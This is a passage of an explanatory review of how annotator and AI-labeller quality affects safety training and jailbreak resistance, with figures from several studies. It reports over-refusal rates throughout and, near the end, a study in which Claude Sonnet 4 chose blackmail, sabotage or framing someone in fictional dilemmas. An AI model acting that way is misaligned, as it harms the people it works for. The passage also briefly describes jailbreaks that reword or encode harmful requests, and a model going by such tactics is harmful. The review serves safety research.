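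In the 44 strictest cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. All 25 non-attitudes concerned social pleasantries or factual questions. These cases are weak evidence about safety labels, since few people have strong feelings about a greeting. The researchers also classified the cases partly by their content, so the results are not independent evidence that certain content causes non-attitudes.

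The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to safety. In that study, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team identified three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
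|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Many individuals rated the two wordings of the app request differently, but these differences cancelled out in the average. The second wording of the reactor request scored 15 points lower on average, and one person rated the two wordings 100 and 0. More annotators would fix the problem of individual variation in the app ratings, but not the drop in the reactor's average.

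This matters for jailbreaks because many attacks reword a harmful request. If annotators judge some wordings more leniently, a model could learn to do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that attackers could exploit this, but they did not train a model to test the claim. The annotators also rated only prompts, so their ratings do not show whether they would prefer a harmful response to a refusal.

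### Do inconsistent annotators make labels too lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and raised the mean rating by 13.2 points. This would mean that inconsistency biases the labels as well as adding noise, but the details of the experiment suggest that the effects are smaller.

For this test, the researchers did not use repeated or reworded prompts. They sorted the prompts by topic and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each topic:

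$$\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the topic}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their ratings, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the topic as across all topics. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1. The researchers split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

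This figure is the gap between the two halves. If they are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

To test the effect on majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so for 11. The published figure of 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Keeping only the consistent half of the annotators would therefore have changed about 11% of labels, which is still a large effect but required discarding the other half.

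The ratio may also make good judgement look like inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm. An annotator might rate a question about how schools record grades as low in harm and a request for pupils' personal details as high. That annotator may be applying one sensible standard, but the difference increases the variance within the topic. Someone who rates everything about pupils' records as harmful looks more consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, training only on labels from the "consistent" annotators could teach a chatbot to refuse whole topics.

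Some results suggest that disagreement depends more on the questions than on the annotators. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between topics accounted for about half of the remaining variance and differences between annotators for about a tenth. Age, politics, education and the other traits tested explained almost none of it. A developer would therefore gain little by trying to identify unreliable annotators from their backgrounds.

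### Finding misread instructions

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) infers each annotator's implicit rules from their labels instead of asking them to explain every label. Such explanations are expensive to collect, and people often cannot describe accurately how they reached a decision.

They first had GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in texts from BeaverTails, then merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A computer marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The concepts describe what a text mentions without judging it. For each annotator, the researchers then fit a simple model that predicts whether that person will label a text unsafe. In one version, the predicted probability is

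$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ appears and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight the annotator seems to give it, and $b$ is a starting value that is normally negative. No concept can make a text look safer. Suppose that $b$ is −3, a mention of weapons has a weight of 2 and step-by-step instructions have a weight of 2.5. A text with neither has a 5% chance of being labelled unsafe, a text that only mentions weapons has a 27% chance, and a text with both has an 82% chance. A second version learns rules instead, such as "unsafe if the text mentions weapons and gives instructions".

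The researchers first tested the method on five AI labellers. The models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels on new texts, so only some of them reached the accuracy of over 80% reported in the paper's abstract. The rule-based version found between 47% and 78% of the texts that a labeller considered unsafe. In a controlled test, the researchers told one AI labeller to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified this difference. The method gives a useful outline of how an annotator judges safety, but it gets many individual decisions wrong.

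The researchers then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people labelled the same 350 conversations. Users had tried to provoke a chatbot, and the annotators had to decide whether its responses were safe. Safety experts provided reference labels. By comparing each person's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels, the researchers found three recurring differences:

- Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user's messages were harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. They had misunderstood what to judge.
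- Some considered it unsafe to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not settle whether this was enough.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful subjects, which the experts had accepted.

The first mistake could weaken safety training directly. If annotators mark a refusal unsafe because the request was harmful, the refusal looks no better than a harmful answer. The third group may have noticed a real risk, since some jailbreaks work up to a harmful request over several turns, and a follow-up question keeps the conversation going. That concern can be valid even if the expert label differs, so the developer needs to decide what the chatbot should do.

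### When annotators hold different values

Clearer instructions cannot settle every disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues compared rules learned from the majority label within different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennial annotators tended to judge this response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The difference may reflect how strongly each group thinks a chatbot should correct false claims. The study used only 350 conversations, so some of these rules may be based on very few examples.

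*PluriHarms* estimates how much differences between annotators affect their harm ratings. Li and colleagues told annotators to use their own values, so disagreement was not a failure to follow instructions. More educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But these traits, together with psychological measures, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Including interactions between the traits raised this to about 7%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

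People with the same background also disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Agreement about toxicity was low within every group they examined, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Recruiting from several groups brings in more perspectives, but one member cannot represent a whole group.

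### Why experts disagree too

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training and expertise remove most of these problems. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four chatbots to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly it stated the chatbot's limits. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

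Agreement was poor on every criterion. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for stating limits to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 for all criteria together.

Averaging helps slowly. If one expert's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of the average of $k$ experts is

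$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Increasing the number of experts from one to three raises reliability from 0.269 to 0.525, which matches the published result. To reach 0.75, the usual standard for excellent agreement, a developer would need nine experts, or 32 for the criterion on stating limits.

These figures can overstate the disagreement. The intraclass correlation is also low when the responses are all of similar quality, because there are few real differences to detect. The experts' scores were typically about half a point from their average on the five-point scale.

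In Jafari and colleagues' figures, annotators disagreed slightly more about responses that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) than about those on suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566), although Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm. Annotators disagreed least about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.461). Disagreement was therefore somewhat greater on dangerous subjects, but substantial on every subject.

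Interviews suggested that the experts had different priorities. The first looked mainly for anything that could hurt the user. The second worried that a safe but cold response would discourage someone from seeking help. The third stressed cultural context. The first and third also applied different standards when scoring how well a response stated the chatbot's limits. The third gave 92% of responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first expert gave a 4 on this criterion, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

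The researchers conclude that more discussion could not resolve such conflicts without forcing experts to abandon their principles. That is convincing for questions such as how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis, but less so for the criterion with the worst agreement. Scores on that criterion would probably have been much closer if the instructions had said whether a response must identify itself as coming from an AI. The experts would then have applied the same rule, even if they disagreed about whether it was wise.

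Each expert also rated each response only once, so the study cannot show whether the ratings reflect stable principles or might have changed on another day. The study shows that experts can disagree this much, but it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot establish whether such disagreement is usual.

### Careless work and annotators who use AI

Some bad labels come from people who do not do the work themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article in the news outlet 404 Media, reported that companies had dismissed contractors working on OpenAI's models for using AI to complete their tasks. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that projects could involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said many had been caught. Another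 admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to a passage of the article quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

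A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. These habits do different amounts of damage. A random choice between two responses is wrong half of the time, while a deliberate reversal is always wrong if the person correctly identifies the worse response. If a share $r$ of labels comes from random choices, a share $s$ from deliberate reversals and the rest are correct, the flip rate is

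$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{2} + s.$$

If 10% of labels are random, the flip rate is 5%. In the earlier example where careful annotators choose the refusal 95% of the time, this reduces the reward gap from 2.94 to 2.25. If 10% of labels are deliberately reversed instead, the gap falls to 1.82.

If annotators secretly copy their labels from an AI model, the labels may be accurate, but annotators who use the same model will share its mistakes. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation even though their labels come from the same source. A developer who openly uses AI labellers can at least measure their errors.

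The contractors' accounts show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether they affect safety labels in particular. Carelessness also cannot explain all the inconsistencies in Ghafouri's data, since the researchers report that they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently.

### Which practices address which causes

The table matches common practices with the problems they address. The last column covers evidence about jailbreaks, not just about better agreement.

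| Practice | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence on jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions with borderline examples | Different readings of the instructions | No direct test |
| "Neither is acceptable" option | Forced choices between two bad responses | Indirect, from selecting pairs by safety |
| "Unsure" option | No real opinion | No direct test |
| Repeated items | No real opinion, careless work | No direct test |
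| Reworded items | Opinions formed on the spot | Argument only |
| Random order | Choices that depend on position | No direct test |
| Screening | Misreading, careless work | No direct test |
| Expert review | Lack of knowledge | No direct test |
| Keeping annotator identities | Differences in values, and tracing other faults | No direct test |

### Clearer questions and more honest answers

Annotators for HH-RLHF received no definition of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving annotators concrete instructions with examples, and asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and completeness instead of asking one question about overall quality. Examples are most useful for borderline prompts. Li and colleagues gave their annotators a question about the weather as an example of the low end of the harm scale, and a request about child trafficking as an example of the high end. People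 disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm, where neither example gives much guidance.

The DICES results suggest that such instructions should say whether to judge the request, the response or the whole conversation, and include examples of a response that changes the subject and one that asks a follow-up question. For jailbreaks, an example of a harmful request presented as fiction could also help, since annotators might otherwise judge the framing instead of what the response reveals. No study has tested this last suggestion on a trained chatbot.

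When both responses are harmful, even a careful annotator has to choose one of them unless there is a "neither is acceptable" option. If annotators choose that option, developers can remove the pair, ask for a safer response, or use the ranking without treating the winner as safe. The evidence that this option helps is indirect. Guan and colleagues found that pairs with one safe and one unsafe response worked best against jailbreaks. The option would help developers find such pairs, although separately labelling each response as safe or unsafe would do this better.

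An "unsure" option instead lets annotators say that they have no opinion or cannot judge, for example because a response contains technical chemistry. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is available. They advise developers to record how often annotators use the option and not to penalise them for it. Frequent use can be a sign that a question is ambiguous. But if annotators are unsure mostly about disguised requests, it would be better to send those pairs to someone who can judge them than to delete them, because they are the examples a chatbot most needs.

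### Checking annotators against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't answer from memory. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each on a $5,000 budget. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels at $0.50 each, or $250.

Researchers can also use repeated items to estimate the flip rate, which corrections such as robust DPO need. The formula for comparing neighbouring texts works here too, without the assumption that different texts have the same true label. An annotator who makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs repeats 82% of their choices, and one who guesses repeats only 50%.

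With the recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of agreement is 82% could easily score anywhere from 65% to nearly 100%. This many repeats is enough to spot someone who guesses on every item, but not to rank careful annotators. An annotator who misses disguised harm every time will also appear perfectly reliable, because their wrong answers match.

Reworded items come closer to testing the weakness that jailbreaks exploit. The suggested method is to write a second version of 10% to 15% of items and show the two versions to different annotators. This needs no extra labels, because each person still sees only one version. If the average judgement differs between the versions, the wording is affecting it. Showing both versions to the same person on different days also reveals which individuals are sensitive to wording, but costs more. In either case, the two versions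 must ask for the same thing. For example, asking whether a response is "accurate" sets a different standard from asking whether it is "accurate and complete".

The natural next experiment would be to find the items whose labels depend on wording, correct those labels, and compare the jailbreak resistance of models trained on the original and corrected labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency improves even a reward model.

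Showing responses in random order keeps their position from biasing the labels towards one model. Suppose a labelling website always shows the newer model's response first, and annotators pick the first response without reading in 10% of cases. The newer model then gains an advantage that collecting more labels will not remove. If the website randomises the order, the same carelessness instead flips about 5% of labels at random, without favouring either model. Showing some pairs a second time in reverse order also lets the developer measure how often position decides the choice.

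### Choosing annotators and using experts

Screening works best when it tests the task itself, like Dai and colleagues' exam on their guidelines. Such an exam can detect people who misread the instructions or don't try, but it also favours people who agree with the developer. It cannot show whether someone will stay careful for months, and the contractors Cox interviewed had already been hired.

Reviewers can look for careless work later. According to Cox, they watch for repetitive wording and very fast completion. According to an internal document, they should not use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead of one clue. When an annotator only clicks on one of two responses, there is no wording to check, so speed and repeated items are more useful.

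Expert review is most valuable when ordinary annotators lack the knowledge to recognise harm. A layperson may not know, for example, whether a described chemical process would work. But even with experts, it matters whether they are asked which answer they prefer or how harmless each answer is. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' preferences between medical answers with their harmlessness ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the preferred answer was rated no higher for harmlessness, usually because the two answers tied. It was rated strictly lower in only 4.0%. A developer who saw only the preferences could not tell which choices had anything to do with safety.

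Storing each annotator's answers under a code instead of a name makes most of these checks possible. The developer can then compare repeated answers, find someone who misread the task and correct all of that person's labels. The code also preserves some of the context that is lost when a dataset contains only the final choices. Jafari and colleagues also recommend recording each expert's general approach before they start. A developer could then see that one psychiatrist scored a response highly because it avoided harm and another marked it down because it was cold.

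### Does filtering remove minority views?

Removing annotators or labels that look unreliable could also exclude people with unusual but sincere views. If a filter compares annotators with the majority, anyone in a consistent minority will look unreliable. The risk is smaller if it checks whether annotators answer a repeated question the same way, because people with firm minority views pass as easily as anyone else. Ghafouri's finding that background hardly predicts inconsistency is reassuring, but it comes from 97 people and cannot rule out small effects. It also doesn't cover minorities defined by their opinions rather than their demographics.

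Majority voting discards minority views even without a filter. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found rules for most demographic groups that identified responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to a model of the majority's judgement. Because the rules can only mark responses as unsafe, the combined model would miss fewer harms that matter to small groups but would also become stricter with every group added. A chatbot trained on its labels could refuse more harmless requests.

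Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping annotators' disagreements in the data improves training. They trained seven models with DPO on ratings of toxicity in responses to prompts about gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority label for each response. However, each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all also provided more training data, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers did not measure the models' resistance to jailbreaks.

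Disagreement between annotators is most worth keeping when it reflects their values. Some of it instead comes from errors, such as guessing or judging the user's message instead of the response. A developer can first reduce these errors with repeated items and clearer instructions. The developer should then decide how to treat the disagreements that remain, because averaging the ratings without deciding sets a policy that nobody chose. If the chatbot is meant to follow a fixed policy, the developer has to choose between the remaining views and state the choice in the instructions. If the aim is to represent what different people consider harmful, the developer should keep their ratings separate.

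## Do written rules and AI labellers give better safety labels?

A developer with a written policy can have an AI labeller apply it to every response in a dataset. This makes labels more consistent and much faster to correct, and in a 2024 comparison, AI labels led to far less over-refusal than human labels. But an AI labeller can misread the same kind of request every time, and following a written policy can mean ranking a useful answer below a needless refusal. OpenAI reports good jailbreak results for models that reason over its policies, but none of the studies below tested how changing only the source of the labels affects jailbreak resistance.

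### Principles applied by an AI judge

*Constitutional AI* replaced human harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgements. It used 16 written principles, many of them general, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. For each pair of responses to a provocative prompt, a language model answered a multiple-choice question based on one principle drawn at random.

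Each label is the probability that one response is better than the other. If the model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, rescaling them to sum to one gives A a 75% chance of being better. Training on this pair pushes the reward model towards a reward gap of about 1.1, so a doubtful label has a limited effect. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which only record which response won. When the AI judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

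They combined 182,831 of these AI-labelled pairs with 135,296 human-labelled pairs on helpfulness, then trained a reward model and a chatbot. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found this chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison doesn't show that the AI judge was better than people at applying the same policy. Crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to choose a response that explained its objection over an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. The human training labels came from an earlier period, when annotators had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion.

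Too much training on the AI labels made the chatbot harsh or made it add stock reassurances to its answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help and didn't require hiring anyone to relabel the data. Other developers have since written their own principles. The Swiss AI Initiative based those for its Apertus model on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

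### Scoring a response against small statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted more control. Their team at OpenAI broke a detailed policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. An AI labeller, which they call a grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

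$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight.

Take the user who asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. Suppose the policy has three rules: refusing earns 3 points, criticising the user costs 2, and giving the requested help costs 5. One response refuses but calls the user despicable. The grader gives the three statements probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.02, so the rules contribute

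$$3(0.98) - 2(0.90) - 5(0.02) = 1.04.$$

With 0.5 points for helpfulness, the total is 1.54. The table compares it with two other responses, using invented numbers throughout.

| Response | Refuses | Criticises the user | Gives the help | Score from rules | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.74 | 0.5 | 3.24 |
| Insulting refusal | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 1.54 |
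| Full instructions | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −4.86 | 4.0 | −0.86 |

Mu and colleagues did not choose their main weights by hand. For each prompt, a language model wrote four responses of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. The researchers then fitted the weights by minimising

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big),$$

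averaged over the pairs. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point, as the polite refusal does here. With only about 20 weights for each type of request, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Each type of request has its own rules. The chatbot earns points for refusing a harmful request and loses points for refusing a harmless one. An automatic filter sorted the training prompts into types, and when it decided that a request deserved an answer, its decision matched human labels 85% of the time. If the filter puts a disguised harmful request among those that deserve an answer, the rules reward the chatbot for complying.

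### How rules compared with human labels in 2024

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. One learned only from helpfulness data. Another also learned from safety labels by experienced annotators, who rated responses from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. The third used the rules, and the researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand to tune its grader.

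| Training | Responses without disallowed content, human evaluation | Harmless prompts answered, human evaluation | Responses without disallowed content, unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model trained on human labels was safer. Every model looks safe in the first column because about 80% of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless. The last column shows a harder test, using 790 real user messages that an automatic filter had marked as unsafe. On these, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content in 4.0% of responses, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. These results rely on the grader's judgements, but two other automatic judges ranked the models in the same order.

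The researchers summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and willingness to answer. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7. The helpfulness-only model scored 95.8, even though it gave disallowed content in almost a third of its responses to the unsafe messages. A high F1 score on mostly harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence of safety. None of these tests used a standard set of jailbreaks.

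The human-labelled data also had to be corrected, because the first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the test. Annotators had rated many good refusals of harmful requests highly, but only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating. The reward model therefore learned to favour refusals in almost all cases, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The researchers added low-rated refusals and trained again, and the table shows the results after this correction. The gap in the data would have mattered less with rules, because the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the chatbot produces one in training.

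The rules can also correct a reward model that already has this fault. In tests on a smaller chatbot, adding them to the reward model trained on human labels reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

This approach depends on a capable grader. The largest one judged 93.6% of statements correctly, while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 responses they had used to tune the grader's instructions, so it may be lower on new responses. Chatbots trained with larger graders refused harmless requests less often, but their safety stayed about the same.

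### Training the model to reason over the policy

With both methods, the chatbot learns only from labels or scores and has to infer the policy behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out a way to teach the policy itself, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety prompts together with the relevant policy text, and collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. An AI judge with access to the policy filters the results.
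3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, with scores from a reward model that can also see the policy.

No human has to write or label the answers. In one published example, a user encodes a request for help in avoiding the police. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the request, detects the attempted trick, checks the policy and refuses. This addresses mismatched generalization directly, because the model first turns an unfamiliar input into a plain request that the policy covers.

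In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also had a better balance between harmful answers and over-refusal on XSTest. These results measure jailbreak resistance, unlike those for rule-based rewards. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety data, so the comparison can't show how much the policy training contributed.

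Later experiments on smaller open models found that reasoning about safety doesn't remove behaviour a model learned earlier. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, researchers trained six small models on policy-based reasoning from seven stronger ones and sampled eight responses to each jailbreak prompt. Many prompts that had produced an unsafe response when sampled once produced safe responses in more than half of the eight samples, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

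When the trained model gave unsafe responses, its internal state was unusually close to that of the same model before safety training. The researchers used this similarity to pick the response that looked least like the earlier model's. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a maths test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

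Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether a model's reasoning has any effect on its decision to refuse. In four open reasoning models, a simple classifier used the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning to predict whether it would refuse, with 76% to 88% accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The reasoning text sometimes switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer.

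They also measured the effect of training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written policies.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Every model improved on one measure and got worse on the other. This suggests that the training mostly changed how readily the models refused, not how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from difficult benchmarks but were not specifically jailbreaks. OpenAI's procedure adds reinforcement learning with access to the policy, which STAR-1 training lacks, so these results don't contradict the ones for o1. But they show that examples of policy-based reasoning are not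 enough on their own.

### Recording the reasons for each label

When an AI judge returns only a verdict, a developer who disagrees with it can't tell whether the judge misread the request, misread the response or misapplied the policy. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) separates these steps. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only answers factual questions. It assigns each prompt one of ten topics and records whether the prompt asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions. It also records whether the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether each response refuses, gives substantive information, adds warnings or points to sources of help.

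Eight fixed rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the chosen response. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

For the request about a partner's messages, the model might record that the topic is privacy and that the user wants a method. One rule classes a refusal as justified and another classes a substantive answer as harmful compliance, so the system chooses the refusal. It stores every answer and the rule it used, so anyone can recompute the label without running the language model again.

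To check the factual answers, Lyu and Rahmani compared them with the most common answer among six people on 200 prompts.

| Question about the prompt | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Historical framing | 96.9% | 0.71 |
| Asks for a method | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 |
| Educational framing | 78.5% | 0.48 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% | 0.46 |

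Some of the disagreement about topics arose because the people chose from four categories and the model chose from ten. The errors on the last two questions are more worrying because nearly all go in one direction. The model labelled 36 prompts as having an educational framing when people did not, and missed one. It labelled 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when people did not, and missed none. On a sensitive topic, wrongly labelling a prompt as a request for instructions makes refusing look justified, so these errors could teach a chatbot to over-refuse.

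These percentages leave out eight prompts that the model did not classify. It declined or encouraged the user to seek help instead. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so the model failed on 36% of that group and on none of the other 178 prompts. It did classify 19 self-harm prompts marked as likely to cause over-refusal.

This problem is easy to miss because the overall success rate is 96%. A developer who drops invalid outputs would lose examples of the requests on which a chatbot most needs training. This study's training data was unaffected because all 356 of its prompts got valid answers. Mu and colleagues avoided relying on a safety-trained labeller by grading with a model trained only for helpfulness, which also identified disallowed content more precisely.

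### How the recorded labels changed refusals

Lyu and Rahmani first let the language model answer the questions about the prompt and the response together. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on which response it saw. They fixed this by having the model answer the questions about each prompt once, without seeing a response, and using those answers for both responses. The change reversed 65 of the remaining 465 labels.

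They trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on both versions of the labels. In a second comparison, they had Llama act as a direct judge on 443 of the same pairs, giving a verdict on each response in a single step. This judge reversed 93 of the labels. The table shows average refusal rates over five training runs.

| Training labels | Harmless but sensitive prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
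| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| 465 pairs, prompt read together with each response | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| 465 pairs, prompt read once | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| 443 pairs, direct judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| 443 pairs, prompt read once | 40.5% | 85.0% |

On the same 443 pairs, the recorded labels led to 5.1 percentage points less over-refusal than the direct judge's labels, with no detectable difference in refusals of toxic prompts. The labelling procedure clearly affected the trained model, even though the same language model judged the pairs in both cases.

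This doesn't show that the recorded labels were more accurate. The researchers selected the pairs using their own system, and most of those pairs favour a helpful answer over a refusal. They counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each response for typical phrases, so a response that wasn't counted as a refusal may still have been harmless. They also did not test jailbreaks.

### Does it help to show the reasons in training?

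Recorded reasons help a developer check labels, but DPO doesn't train the chatbot on them. Anthropic has tested the effect of including reasons in the training responses themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. These tests measure the model's own misbehaviour, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

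| Additional training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 examples of the model acting well, but it helped little until the responses also explained why the action was right. The advice dataset worked even better, although it was a tenth of the size and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. It also gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehaviour, so its benefits extended beyond situations like those in the main test.

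Most of that benefit came from having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the response. The rewriting may have improved other aspects of the responses besides the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with their RLHF reward model, but this worked even worse than selecting for good actions. They think the reward model was a poor judge of such situations, which differed from the ordinary chats that made up most of their safety training at the time.

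The jailbreak experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this finding, since explained refusals protected a model far better than unexplained ones. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for including reasons in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow weakness such as one specific jailbreak.

### Consistency and its risks

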